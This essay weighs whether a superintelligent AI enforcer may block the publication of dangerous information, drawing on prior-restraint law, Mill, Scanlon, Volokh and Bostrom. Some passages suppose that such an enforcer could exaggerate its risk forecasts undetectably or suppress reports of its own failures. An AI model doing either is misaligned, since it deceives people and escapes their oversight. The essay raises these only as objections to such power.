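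Suppose the scientist's method would save 500 patients. The enforcer estimates that publication raises the chance of an attack from 1% to 3%, and that an attack would kill 10,000 people. Publication then adds 200 expected deaths (2% of 10,000), for a net expected gain of 300 lives. If an attack would instead kill 100,000 people, publication adds 2,000 expected deaths, for a net expected loss of 1,500 lives.

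Under Nozick's side constraints, no one may restrain the scientist merely because the second sum comes out against her, except perhaps to prevent a catastrophe, a case he left open. Comparing deaths with deaths also makes the rule look easier to apply than it usually is. If the method relieved pain instead of saving lives, someone other than the enforcer would have to decide how many years of relief are worth one death.

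### Low probabilities of catastrophe

In the second version of the example, the enforcer estimates a 97% chance that no attack will happen even if the paper is published. The rule still favours stopping the paper. The case against restraint is that 500 lives are at stake, so restraint is justified for an attack that would kill 100,000 people if publication raises its probability by more than half a percentage point. For an attack that would kill 10 million, the threshold is 1 in 20,000.

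The argument from prediction does not apply in this case. Its third step is that the enforcer foresees the reader's choice, but an enforcer that expects no attack has not foreseen a choice to attack. The justification for restraint is now the size of the possible harm, and a committee of human experts could make the same argument with a rough estimate. This reasoning is closer to Alexander and Ferzan's theory of risk.

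The enforcer would still have to estimate small probabilities correctly. If publication raises the chance of the 100,000-death attack by 0.2 percentage points instead of 2, it adds 200 expected deaths and the scientist should publish. The enforcer could hardly learn from experience which figure is right. A statistician would need about 600 similar publications without an attack to say with 95% confidence that the risk from each was below half a percentage point. There may not be that many, so the enforcer would have to rely on its understanding of how such attacks come about.

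Tiny probabilities could also make the rule ban too much. If a textbook has a one in a billion chance of contributing to the deaths of 8 billion people, its expected toll is eight deaths. A government that followed the rule mechanically would suppress the book unless its benefits were worth at least eight lives. Few people would accept that, and the same reasoning might apply to almost any work on chemistry, biology or computing.

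A supporter of restraint can answer that the enforcer should ignore probabilities too small to estimate. That seems sensible, but people disagree about where to set the threshold, and the same threshold has to apply to benefits. Suppose the scientist's method has a 0.1% chance of stopping a natural epidemic that would kill 10 million people. The method would then save 10,000 lives in expectation, five times the expected deaths from the attack that kills 100,000. Counting remote disasters but not remote cures biases the comparison towards restraint.

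### Forecasts that nobody can test

If the enforcer stops the paper and no attack follows, its supporters will say it prevented one, and its critics will say there was never going to be one. Both explanations fit what happened, because stopping the paper removed the only direct test of the forecast.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes encountering it while helping a company that made small loans. The company knew whether approved borrowers had repaid, but it had no such records for people it had turned down, so it couldn't tell whether an AI that recommended lending to them was right. The same problem arises with bail. As *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains, a judge who detains a defendant before trial can't observe whether he would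 have appeared in court or committed another crime if released.

The enforcer can wrongly allow a publication or wrongly stop one, and the second mistake is harder to see. D'Amour notes a similar difference in lending, where a bad loan mainly hurts the lender, which can see the loss, while a wrongful refusal mainly hurts the applicant and leaves no record. When the enforcer wrongly allows a publication, everyone can see the resulting attack, but wrongly stopping one harms the scientist, as well as patients who may never know that a treatment was possible. An enforcer that learned only from visible mistakes would become steadily more cautious.

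*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that learning from incomplete records can produce the largest error the model allows. In its example, adapted here to loans, every applicant would repay, but the lender approves only one type of applicant, a tenth of the total. All of them repay, so the model gives their type the greatest weight it can, although with complete records it would give that type no weight. An enforcer that allowed only one kind of research could similarly become increasingly confident that this kind was safe, and never find out that the research it had stopped was safe too.

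Valdrighi and colleagues propose a partial remedy: estimate a plausible range for the missing outcomes and plan for the worst case within it. In their lending experiments, this worked nearly as well as having complete records. But it works best when the range is narrow, and for a new weapon the plausible range may run from no deaths to millions. Planning for the worst case would then lead back to restraint without showing that the forecast was right.

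The enforcer could also test its forecasts by experiment. It could take 200 publications that it expects to help burglars, release a random half, and count the burglaries that follow. D'Amour describes how randomised trials can limit the uncertainty about an AI's decisions even when some outcomes remain hidden. But no one would release a random half of the papers that might enable a mass killing, so the forecasts with the highest stakes, which provide the strongest case for restraint, are the hardest to test.

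Someone could also test the enforcer on the past by giving it only the information available in, say, 1990, asking it which works readers would misuse, and comparing its answers with what happened. The test would work only if the enforcer had not already learned the outcomes. Free countries have stopped few publications, so their history contains much better evidence about how readers use what is published than banks have about whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. Good results would be evidence of skill, but mostly at predicting ordinary crimes, since catastrophic misuse has been rare.

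Even an enforcer that had forecast misuse accurately in the past might become less accurate once it began to act on its forecasts. Publishers might keep dangerous work secret instead of submitting it, and misusers might avoid publications they thought the enforcer was watching. Researchers call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern thought this influence invalidated any economic forecast published with enough authority. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) covers both self-defeating and self-fulfilling forecasts.

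Morgenstern was too pessimistic, because a forecaster can sometimes allow for its own influence. Suppose a bank hires more guards when the enforcer announces a higher risk of robbery, so that announcing a probability of *q* makes the actual probability 0.8 − 0.6*q*. An announcement of 50% leads to an actual risk of 50%, so the forecast is correct even though it affected the result. The enforcer avoids the paradox of predictability by announcing a probability instead of a definite yes or no.

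But the enforcer could prevent more robberies by exaggerating the risk than by announcing it correctly. If it announces that a robbery is certain, the bank hires so many guards that the risk falls to 20%. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) makes the general point that forecasters can always find predictions that match the outcomes they influence, but that such predictions are not always desirable. An enforcer whose only purpose is to prevent force would have a reason to exaggerate. A publisher who received its warning could not tell whether it was exaggerated, and if she then withheld her work, nobody would find out.

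## Prior restraint and the reasons for protecting speech

English and American law makes it much harder for a judge to stop a publication because of what an official predicts it will cause than to penalise the publisher afterwards. Teaching American History's *Near v. Minnesota* traces the American rule back to England's licensing laws, which let officials approve or refuse a work before it was printed. After those laws had lapsed, the jurist William Blackstone described the resulting freedom in his *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765–1769). He considered the press free if the government did not restrain publications in advance, although a writer could still be punished for publishing something criminal.

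One reason for the difference is that a court can see what a published work says and whom it has hurt, but has only a prediction when it blocks a work before publication. The public also cannot read the blocked work to judge whether the court was right.

Blackstone also assumed that the publisher may have done something punishable. The honest publisher of the alarm plans has probably committed no offence, so restraint would not take the place of a later penalty. If courts are reluctant to stop a libel that they could punish, they should be more reluctant to stop a work that they could not. A supporter of restraint will answer that courts can wait to act against a libel because damages repair much of the harm, whereas no remedy can undo a killing.

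The American rule took its modern form in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). A 1925 Minnesota law allowed judges to shut down a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. In the autumn of 1927, the *Saturday Press* of Minneapolis published nine issues claiming that a Jewish gangster controlled gambling and bootlegging in the city while officials neglected their duties. The county attorney, whom the paper had accused of inaction, sued. He offered no evidence beyond his complaint and the issues. The judge permanently barred the defendants from publishing any such newspaper under any name.

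The Supreme Court reversed the decision by five votes to four, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Near v. Minnesota*. Chief Justice Hughes called the procedure "the essence of censorship" because a publisher had to satisfy a judge that his charges were true and that he had good motives for printing them. Under *Near*, the publisher of the alarm plans should not have to satisfy a judge on these points, though she probably could.

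Minnesota's courts had also defended the law as a way to prevent assaults and other crimes, and the Supreme Court rejected that argument too. According to the *Saturday Press*, gangsters had shot one of its publishers after the first issue. If predicted violence were enough to justify silencing a newspaper, its enemies could use violence to get it shut down. An accurate enforcer might make this easier, because gangsters who wanted to stop a report would only have to sincerely intend to kill someone if it appeared. The enforcer would correctly predict the killing and block the report.

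Hughes did allow some exceptions, such as stopping a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. This exception bears on the intervening-agency doctrine, because the government may evidently restrain the newspaper even though a ship is sunk only if an enemy captain decides to attack it. But the enemy has already decided to sink troopships and needs only to know where they are. He resembles the terrorist who has already resolved to kill, so the exception gives little support for stopping a work that might help the contented student years later.

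### How sure a court must be

The leading case on how much certainty a court needs is the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971). The *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* had obtained the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam, and the government asked the courts to stop them from publishing it. The Court said in a short opinion that any prior restraint faces a "heavy presumption" against its validity, and that the government had not overcome it. The justices gave their reasons separately, and Justices Black and Douglas thought the First Amendment left no room for such restraints.

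Justice Stewart took a less absolute view. In his U.S. Supreme Court opinion, he accepted that the government was right about some of the documents, but he ruled for the newspapers because he could not say that disclosing any of them would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. Under this test, a court may have to allow a publication even if it believes that harm is likely.

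### The hydrogen-bomb article

Eight years later a judge did find the danger great enough. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had worked out from unclassified sources how a hydrogen bomb operates. He explained it in "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It", an article for the Wisconsin magazine *The Progressive*. Morland and his editor, Erwin Knoll, believed that official secrecy did little for the country's security and kept citizens from debating nuclear weapons properly.

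In February 1979 the magazine sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that a significant part of the article was secret under the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts data on the design of nuclear weapons. They offered to help rewrite that part. The magazine declined, and the government sued on 8 March.

Judge Robert Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, acknowledged how little he could be sure of. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, the experts agreed that the article was accurate but disagreed about whether it was dangerous. The physicist Hans Bethe told the court that the public literature did not reveal the design, but other scientists thought that competent colleagues could deduce it from public sources. According to one statement in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, a collection of extracts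 from the affidavits, eleven lines of the manuscript contained the basic secret. Warren considered appointing his own panel of experts, but decided that this would merely produce more opinions.

He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid approaches that don't work. He recalled that French physicists in the late 1930s had not fully accounted for a basic feature of nuclear chain reactions, and that no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. Only five countries had the hydrogen bomb in 1979, although the United States had first exploded one about 26 years earlier.

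His main argument was about what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct that mistake, whereas nobody could correct a nuclear war that he might help to bring about by allowing it. He also thought that the public could debate nuclear policy without knowing how to build the bomb. On 26 March he gave the two sides until two o'clock that afternoon to accept mediation by a panel of weapons scientists, media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge. They did not agree, and he issued the injunction. As far as he knew, no American court had ever restrained a publication in this way.

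The injunction lasted about six months. Other newspapers published the secret while the magazine was appealing, and the government gave up. *The Progressive* printed the article that November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The appeals court dismissed the case, so no higher court decided whether the judge had been right.

Judge Warren said that the government had met Stewart's test, but that is true only if faster progress towards a bomb counts as the damage. He found that the article "could" help a country move faster, and a country that gets a bomb sooner may never use it. His argument from the disparity of risk does not require certainty, because it compares a small chance of an enormous harm with a smaller harm that is sure to happen. It therefore shares the weakness of other arguments from tiny probabilities of catastrophe.

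Because the injunction failed, people could see what happened after the article was published, which a successful injunction would have prevented. No nuclear war followed, but this is weak evidence against Judge Warren, who never claimed that war was likely. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh makes a better criticism in *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005). He points out that any country with the industry to build a hydrogen bomb probably also had scientists who could work out the design. If so, the publication would have made little difference.

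### Whether the enforcer could supply the certainty

The enforcer could have answered questions that the experts in 1979 could not. It might have said which governments would use Morland's article, how many months the article would save them, and what they would do with the bomb. Suppose it had forecast that publication would raise the chance of a nuclear attack by 1 in 10,000. That forecast would have been far better evidence than the affidavits, and it would have shown that disclosure would not "surely" cause the damage. Most dangerous publications probably do not lead to catastrophe, so an accurate forecaster applying Stewart's test would often have to find against the government.

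The alarm plans and the scientific method fail the test for different reasons. With enough readers, someone will almost certainly use the alarm plans for a burglary, but the bank can recover or replace its money. A mass killing using the scientific method would be irreparable, but the enforcer may put its probability at only 3%. A forecast could satisfy the whole test in a case like that of the terrorist who has made his decision, has his equipment and needs only the method. The enforcer might know that he would surely carry out the attack, which a human official could not know. But with a forecast this detailed, the enforcer would also know whom to arrest.

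A supporter of restraint can reply that Stewart's test is too strict for a reliable forecaster. Officials exaggerate and make mistakes, so demanding certainty from them gives a court a margin of safety. If the enforcer's estimate of 3% is reliable, the court doesn't need that margin and can ask whether a 3% chance of 100,000 deaths is acceptable. This is a reasonable argument for changing the test, but the new test would again require weighing deaths against benefits, which the enforcer has no authority to do.

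### Mill and the sale of poisons

One objection to early restraint applies even when forecasts are accurate. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill agrees that governments may take precautions against crime as well as punish it, but he thinks the power to prevent is much easier to abuse than the power to punish. He says almost any legitimate freedom could be represented, "and fairly too", as making some crime easier. Mill thus concedes that officials who make this claim may be telling the truth. They could connect chemistry lessons, street maps and unlocked libraries with future crimes, and if that were enough to justify restraint, little freedom would remain.

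Mill's example is the sale of poisons. If people bought poison only to commit murder, the government could ban it. Since they also buy it for innocent purposes, a ban would harm innocent buyers too. Mill regards such restrictions chiefly as an interference with the buyer's liberty. He would let the government require a warning label, because no buyer can wish not to know that a substance is poisonous. He opposes requiring a medical certificate for every purchase, because that would make poison expensive for everyone and sometimes impossible to get.

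He suggests a register instead. The seller would write down the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, the kind and amount of poison, and the purpose the buyer gave. Sometimes a third person would have to be present. An honest buyer would lose very little, while a murderer would find it harder to escape detection.

The scientist could publish her method on similar terms, by giving it to any reader who identifies himself and states his purpose. This would restrict readers much less than an injunction, but it has drawbacks that a register of poisons does not. A reader can copy the method for his friends, which a buyer cannot do with a bottle of poison. The authorities could also learn something about what people think from a register of what they read. And the register works by making detection likely, so it would not deter a killer who expects to die in his attack.

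Mill also allows anyone to interfere with a person who is "evidently preparing" to commit a crime. On this basis, the enforcer could interfere with a reader who is collecting materials for an attack. Individual forecasts would also let it withhold the method only from future misusers, which would answer Mill's complaint that restricting the guilty also restricts the innocent. But the contented student is not preparing anything, so Mill's permission would not cover interfering with him.

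### Reasons and recipes

In his 1972 article *A Theory of Freedom of Expression*, T. M. Scanlon defended a principle of free speech that he named the Millian principle, after Mill. Under this principle, two kinds of harm may not count as reasons for restricting speech, even if they would not have happened without the speech. One is the harm of coming to hold false beliefs, and the other is the harm people do because the speech persuaded them that an act was worth doing. Scanlon argued that autonomous people see themselves as the judges of what to believe and how to act, so they could not accept a government's claim that it must protect them from being persuaded. He also held that when someone acts on an argument, that person's own judgment supersedes the speaker's contribution.

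Scanlon did not extend this protection to every kind of information. He imagined a misanthropic inventor who discovers how anybody can make nerve gas in a kitchen. He thought the law could forbid the inventor to hand out the recipe, just as it could forbid him to hand out the gas. The recipe gives people who already want to kill the means to do so, rather than persuading anyone that killing is worthwhile.

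Under this distinction, even if the enforcer forecast with perfect accuracy that a political essay would persuade ten readers to become assassins, the Millian principle would forbid it to count the assassinations as a reason to block the essay. But the principle does not protect the alarm plans or the scientific method, because they give readers the means to do harm. Volokh notes that the principle doesn't condemn them either, because Scanlon allowed that other arguments might protect what his principle left out.

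The law of causation tends to support the opposite distinction, since Gardner holds people more answerable for giving others reasons to act than for giving them opportunities. On his account, the publisher of the alarm plans is therefore less answerable than a pamphleteer who persuades his readers that robbing banks is just, whereas Scanlon's account favors the pamphleteer.

Part of this conflict is only a difference in wording. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare interpret Scanlon as protecting speech that helps a person see what reasons he has, but not threats, orders or offers of payment, which change those reasons. Someone who hires a killer is therefore responsible on both views. The notes also raise the question of whether a man who persuades someone to rob a bank is less responsible for the robbery than the getaway driver.

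The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* describes Scanlon's theory as a constraint on how a state may justify its laws. On this reading, a persuader can share the blame for a robbery even if the state may not silence him to prevent it. The publisher of the alarm plans may deserve little or no blame, and Scanlon's principle would still let the state cite the burglaries as a reason for restricting her. This might be useful to an ordinary government, but it would not help an enforcer bound by side constraints, because the burglaries alone do not entitle it to restrain her.

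In *Why Not Base Free Speech on Autonomy or Democracy?*, Scanlon (2011) says he was mistaken to base the principle on autonomy because that basis was too broad. It would rule out laws against false advertising, for example, if their purpose was to stop customers from forming false beliefs. He still accepts the rule about false beliefs for public discussion of how people should govern themselves. For other speech, he would look at the interests that free speech serves. Speakers want to reach others, audiences want information and opinions on everything from politics to science and sex, and everyone benefits from living in a society where people can have these things. A right to free speech limits what governments may do because some powers would threaten those interests.

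This later view supports arguments both for and against restraint. It gives weight to readers who want the scientist's method for honest purposes, whom the 1972 principle did not protect. But whether a power threatens people's interests depends partly on who holds it and how well they use it. A supporter of restraint could argue that citizens may safely give an accurate enforcer a power they should refuse to a government ministry.

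### Works that most readers use well

Volokh compares information that helps criminals to other products with both lawful and criminal uses, such as guns and video recorders. The seller usually cannot know which customers will misuse them. He therefore thinks that selling chemistry books to the public differs from personally helping a criminal build a bomb, even if the bookseller knows that some buyers will commit crimes.

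He would allow the law to restrict such information in three situations: when someone gives it to a few people, knowing they are likely to use it for a crime; when it has almost no lawful use, as with other people's passwords; and when it could help cause extraordinary harm, such as a nuclear or biological attack that kills tens of thousands. Otherwise he would protect it, even if that led to some additional murders. He says Americans already run such risks for the sake of other constitutional rights, in a country that then had more than 17,000 homicides a year.

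This proposal would probably protect the alarm plans, because customers can learn from them how well a bank guards their money. It probably would not protect Nozick's leaflet for burglars, which has almost no lawful use. The scientist could publish if an attack might kill 1,000 people, but a court could stop her if it might kill 100,000.

Volokh does not require the danger from instructions to be immediate. Courts protect a speaker who merely urges crime at some later time, because listeners can calm down or hear the other side. But instructions appeal to people who plan, and are as dangerous months before a bombing as on the day before. If he is right, the word "immediate" in Stewart's test makes little sense for the scientist's method.

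Volokh also tentatively leaves probability out of his exception for extraordinary harm, because courts could not estimate it. His rule therefore treats a paper with a one in a million chance of causing a plague the same as a paper with a one in ten chance. The enforcer might be able to estimate these probabilities reliably. Some publishers would then benefit, because a court could release the first paper and stop only the second.

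Volokh's worries about the exception itself would remain. Judges might gradually apply it to lesser harms, since it is hard to explain why a ban on bomb recipes is valid and a ban on drug recipes is not. Secrecy might also hinder defensive research more than it hinders attackers. He mentions a 2001 paper on a mousepox virus that could overcome vaccination. Publishing it alerted governments to a real danger but also showed others that such a virus was possible.

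Suppressing information has become harder too. After the publisher of the contract-killing manual in *Rice v. Paladin* settled, people opposed to censorship put free copies online, so the book became easier to find. Volokh thinks a government could make such material appreciably harder to find by forcing internet providers and search engines to block it, but that this would be more intrusive than any American internet regulation of the time. The enforcer could presumably block such material well, but to keep one recipe from ten misusers, it would have to control what everybody else could find.

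### What accuracy cannot answer

The magazine's lawyers in *Progressive* objected to a restraint based on "surmise or conjecture". Accurate forecasts answer this objection, at least where somebody can check their accuracy. With them, a court would also stop fewer harmless works by mistake. A precise enforcer might reach its decision in seconds. It might remove eleven lines from an article, whereas the judge in *Near* banned a newspaper's future issues.

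Other objections would remain even if every forecast were correct. One is the loss to readers who would do no harm with the work. If ten of a work's million readers would misuse it, an injunction also takes it away from the other 999,990, who lose the chance to examine the evidence and make up their own minds.

A defender of the enforcer can argue, as Judge Warren did, that people do not need technical details for a public debate. The enforcer could let the publisher print everything except the dangerous part. But Morland's details were his evidence that the secret was not safe. Similarly, customers who read only that a bank is badly guarded have to trust the writer, and the bank will deny it. The defender's argument is stronger when the dangerous part is a method for making a medical treatment. Patients can usually get the treatment without knowing how to make it, provided that approved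 laboratories have the method, but other scientists would still lose the chance to check and improve the method.

Another objection is that censors protect themselves. Justice Douglas wrote in the U.S. Supreme Court's Pentagon Papers decision that the main purpose of the First Amendment was to stop governments from suppressing embarrassing information. The documents in that case were all history, none of it more recent than 1968, and were highly relevant to a debate about a war still going on. An official whose forecasts were perfectly accurate might still choose to forecast only the harms of publications that embarrassed him.

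The enforcer could suppress reports of its own failures even if, as the defender will say, it has no career or reputation to protect and its authority covers only force and fraud. Suppose a journalist discovers that the enforcer's surveillance fails in certain buildings, or that it regularly misjudges people from one region. Citizens need this information to decide whether to trust the enforcer, but burglars can use it to avoid being caught. The enforcer could truthfully forecast misuse and suppress the report without any wish to protect itself. Volokh describes the same conflict over reports of secret wiretaps by police, which help citizens notice misconduct and help suspects escape.

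A better reply is to instruct the enforcer not to stop any publication about its own conduct, or to leave the decision to an independent court. The people who write those instructions would have to accept that some burglars would benefit. They would also need oversight. *Freedom of Expression and the Liberalism of Fear* argues that Mill's darker view of human nature is a good reason to tolerate even much false and hateful speech. Although an artificial enforcer may not share human nature, Mill's view still applies to the people who decide what counts as fraud.

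Finally, it can be impossible to explain the danger in open court without spreading the dangerous information. When the magazine asked Judge Warren to lift the injunction in June 1979, he heard the argument in private. The mediators he had proposed would have needed security clearance. Such secrecy makes it hard for the public to tell whether a judge has been careful or merely deferential. The enforcer's explanations would be more dangerous than the government's were, because proving that a reader will use the method in an attack might require describing an attack the reader has not yet thought of.

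The defender can point out that the scientist already knows her own method, so a private hearing need not hide it from her. The court could appoint an advocate who is allowed to see the rest, including the reader's name, and to challenge the forecast on her behalf. This would give her real protection, although the advocate could not ask her about evidence she was not allowed to see, and perhaps no human advocate could follow a superintelligence's reasoning. The court could also publish the whole record once the danger had passed. That might take a year for the alarm plans, until the banks had replaced their equipment, but the record on the scientist's method would have to stay private until somebody found a defence against the attack, which may never happen.

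## When publication is the last point at which harm can be stopped

The case for early restraint is strongest when a penalty after publication would come too late to prevent the harm. The reason for restraint is then to protect the people whom a misuser would kill with a scientist's published method, which doesn't require blaming the publisher.

1. The victims have a right not to be killed, and the enforcer's job is to protect that right.
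2. Nobody can undo the killings or compensate the dead.
3. Once readers have copied the method, nobody can recall it.
4. After publication, nothing the enforcer could do would reliably prevent the attack.
5. Withholding the method costs the publisher little compared with what the victims would lose.
6. So the enforcer may stop the publication.

The argument does not apply to the bank's alarm plans, because a court can order a burglar to repay the bank. Even in the scientist's case, the argument also requires the principle that the enforcer may impose a small burden on an innocent person when nothing else will prevent a far greater wrong. Nozick would ordinarily reject this principle, since his minimal state may not make some citizens help others.

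A supporter of restraint can answer that the scientist is being asked only to avoid giving a killer something he lacks, not to rescue anyone. The distinction is fair, but a duty to avoid this would also require a shopkeeper to close on any day when a poisoner might come in. The duty is easier to accept if it covers only catastrophes, a case Nozick left open.

The fifth premise also leaves out patients who would have benefited from the method. Withholding it harms them too, and may harm some of them as much as misuse would harm its victims.

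### When destruction becomes cheap

The fear behind the argument is that some discovery will let almost anyone kill on a huge scale. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn mostly white balls, which are beneficial, and some grey ones, which do moderate harm or have mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody knows how to uninvent a technology.

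Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Later work showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only glass, metal and a battery. He thinks hundreds of people would each have destroyed at least one city. In a large enough population, a few people will do almost anything, whether from hatred, delusion or curiosity. The threat of punishment does not deter those he calls the "apocalyptic residual", who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

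Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless states become much better at policing their citizens and cooperating with each other. Devastation here means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

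The more damage a weapon does, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a disease that kills billions, civilisation would probably last only a few years. The scientist's method falls well short of threatening civilisation. An attack that kills 100,000 people is a catastrophe, but misusers would have to carry out 12,000 of them to kill 15% of the world's population, or about 1.2 billion people.

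Bostrom's hypothesis supports the first three premises, but he has little faith in suppression and calls censorship "at best a stopgap". In his thought experiment, Szilard cannot persuade other physicists to keep quiet without telling them what to keep quiet about. If the government closes the physics departments, the dismissed physicists will wonder why, and some of them will figure out the reason. Scientists abroad will make the discovery independently.

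He does think delay can help. Even if people will eventually develop every possible technology, it matters whether the vaccine comes before or after the disease. But for destruction that is easy to cause and will always remain possible, he considers preventive policing the most general remedy. States would watch people closely enough to intercept anyone who begins to prepare an attack. An enforcer that can forecast individual crimes already has much of that ability, which is a reason to doubt the fourth premise.

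### When the enforcer can name the misuser

Suppose the enforcer knows that a particular terrorist will use the scientist's method next spring. It can warn him that it knows, keep him from getting the paper, watch him, block his purchase of equipment, or stop him on his way to the attack. Publication is the last chance to save his victims only if all of these measures would fail.

Better forecasts of what a reader will do therefore strengthen the case for restraining a publisher because she is answerable for predicted misuse, but weaken the case for restraining her because publication is the last chance to prevent harm.

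The effect can reverse a comparison of expected harm. In the earlier example, publication added 2,000 expected deaths and saved 500 patients. If the figure of 2,000 assumes that nobody intervenes, and the enforcer could stop 90% of the attacks, publication adds 200 expected deaths and is worth allowing. Expected deaths equal the number of patients saved when the enforcer can stop 75% of the attacks.

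The fourth premise can still be true if the enforcer has only an aggregate forecast, or if there are too many misusers for it to stop them all. Suppose it stops each attempt with 99.9% reliability, and that the attempts are independent. With ten misusers, there is about a 1% chance that any of them succeeds. But Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. In a world of eight billion people, that is over 8,000 potential attackers. If each tried once, about eight would succeed, which would be too many if each success destroyed a city.

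The enforcer also has far more opportunities to stop a misuser who needs months and unusual equipment than one who can finish in an afternoon with things already in his kitchen. Preparations may look the same as ordinary cooking or laboratory work until the last moment.

The method may also outlast the enforcer. Neyman's proposal in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* would let the major powers agree to change the night watchman's duties or retire it. If the scientist publishes because the enforcer can stop every misuser, and the enforcer is retired twenty years later, the method will still be in libraries. A defender of the publisher can reply that suppression depends on the enforcer too, since somebody could publish the method as soon as the enforcer was gone. But the years of secrecy might have given people time to develop a defence.

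### The heckler's veto

Opponents of a speaker sometimes threaten to riot if she appears. If the police respond by cancelling her speech, lawyers call this a heckler's veto. American courts generally hold that the authorities may not silence a speaker because listeners threaten violence, and expect the police to control the crowd instead.

One reason for the principle is that giving in to threats encourages more of them. That reason hardly applies to the scientist, because the misuser wants her to publish and gains nothing if the enforcer stops her. But the principle also reflects the view that the police should restrain the rioters, who are threatening force, and leave the speaker alone. That view applies to the scientist as much as to someone speaking from a platform.

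Police can protect a speaker from a hostile crowd by stopping the people who throw bottles, because they can see who is throwing them. It has always been harder to protect a publisher this way. Officials could not tell which of a million readers was planning a murder, so they could try to prevent it only by acting against the publisher. If a superintelligence can predict which reader will commit the murder, an enforcer can act against that reader instead. If it can predict only that some reader will, the enforcer can still act only against the publisher.

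A supporter of restraint can point out that crowds sometimes overwhelm the police. If ten officers face 10,000 rioters, it may be reasonable for them to take the speaker to safety, even against her will. But she can come back next week, when there are more officers. The example supports delaying the scientist's paper until the enforcer is ready for the misusers, but it gives much less support to banning the paper permanently.

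### Other ways to prevent the harm

Stopping a publication is one of several measures the enforcer could take. These measures differ in who bears the burden and how much the enforcer has to know.

| Measure | Who bears the burden | Forecast needed | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | The publisher and all honest readers | Aggregate | Someone leaks or rediscovers the work |
| Delay | The publisher and honest readers, for a time | Aggregate, with an estimate of when a defence will be ready | No defence arrives, or someone else publishes first |
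| Redaction | Readers who need the missing details | Aggregate, with knowledge of which details misusers need | Misusers work out the missing details |
| Access by reader | Readers who must identify themselves or whom the enforcer wrongly refuses | Individual, or a rough guide such as the reader's job | An approved reader passes on a copy |
| Warning | The suspected misuser, or victims who must protect themselves | Individual for a misuser, aggregate for victims | The misuser is determined and the victims have no defence |
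| Surveillance | Everyone under observation, nearly all of them innocent | Aggregate, though an individual forecast narrows the search | Preparations are quick or look innocent |
| Interception | The misuser and anyone mistaken for him | Individual, with a time and place | There are too many attacks or too little time |
| Later punishment | The offender, after the victims have suffered the harm | None | The offender does not fear punishment, or nobody can repair the harm |

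Suppressing a publication mainly burdens people who will do nothing wrong, though it requires the enforcer to know the least about individual readers. Intercepting the misuser requires the most knowledge but burdens no one else if the forecast is right. An enforcer should therefore shift from suppression toward interception as its forecasts improve.

The pre-crime objection still limits what the enforcer may do to a named reader who, like the contented student, has not begun to prepare an attack.

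### What AI companies held back in 2026

AI companies have tried several of these measures. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reports that the company kept it from the public and gave it to a consortium of technology companies through the Project Glasswing programme.

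The defenders made good use of their head start. According to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026), Mozilla used Mythos in the first month to fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found. Mythos flagged more than 10,000 previously unknown serious flaws across roughly 50 partners. The second figure is a weaker measure of how much safer the software became, because it counts flaws whether or not they were fixed.

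The restriction was also short. In June, less than three months after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the model's safeguards prevent ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biological capabilities. In this respect, the public version resembles a redacted book. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards removed. Anthropic therefore combined a delay with different levels of access for different users.

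A scientist could not copy this arrangement exactly, because a laboratory that has received her method can keep it, and nobody could withdraw a scientific paper the way Anthropic can cut off a customer. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page records that Mythos 5 became unavailable for a time, and that the company restored it for a set of American organisations after the government lifted export controls.

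Anthropic was also restricting its own product. An American executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government access to certain powerful models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them, but R&D World notes that the framework is voluntary. These examples are evidence that partial measures can work, but they do not establish that an enforcer may impose them on a publisher who refuses.

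In December 2026 the companies faced a problem closer to the scientist's, because the discovery itself was dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported the weaknesses to the American government, restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods. They told the public that the weaknesses existed and supported a faster move to newer standards, which rely on different mathematics. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027.

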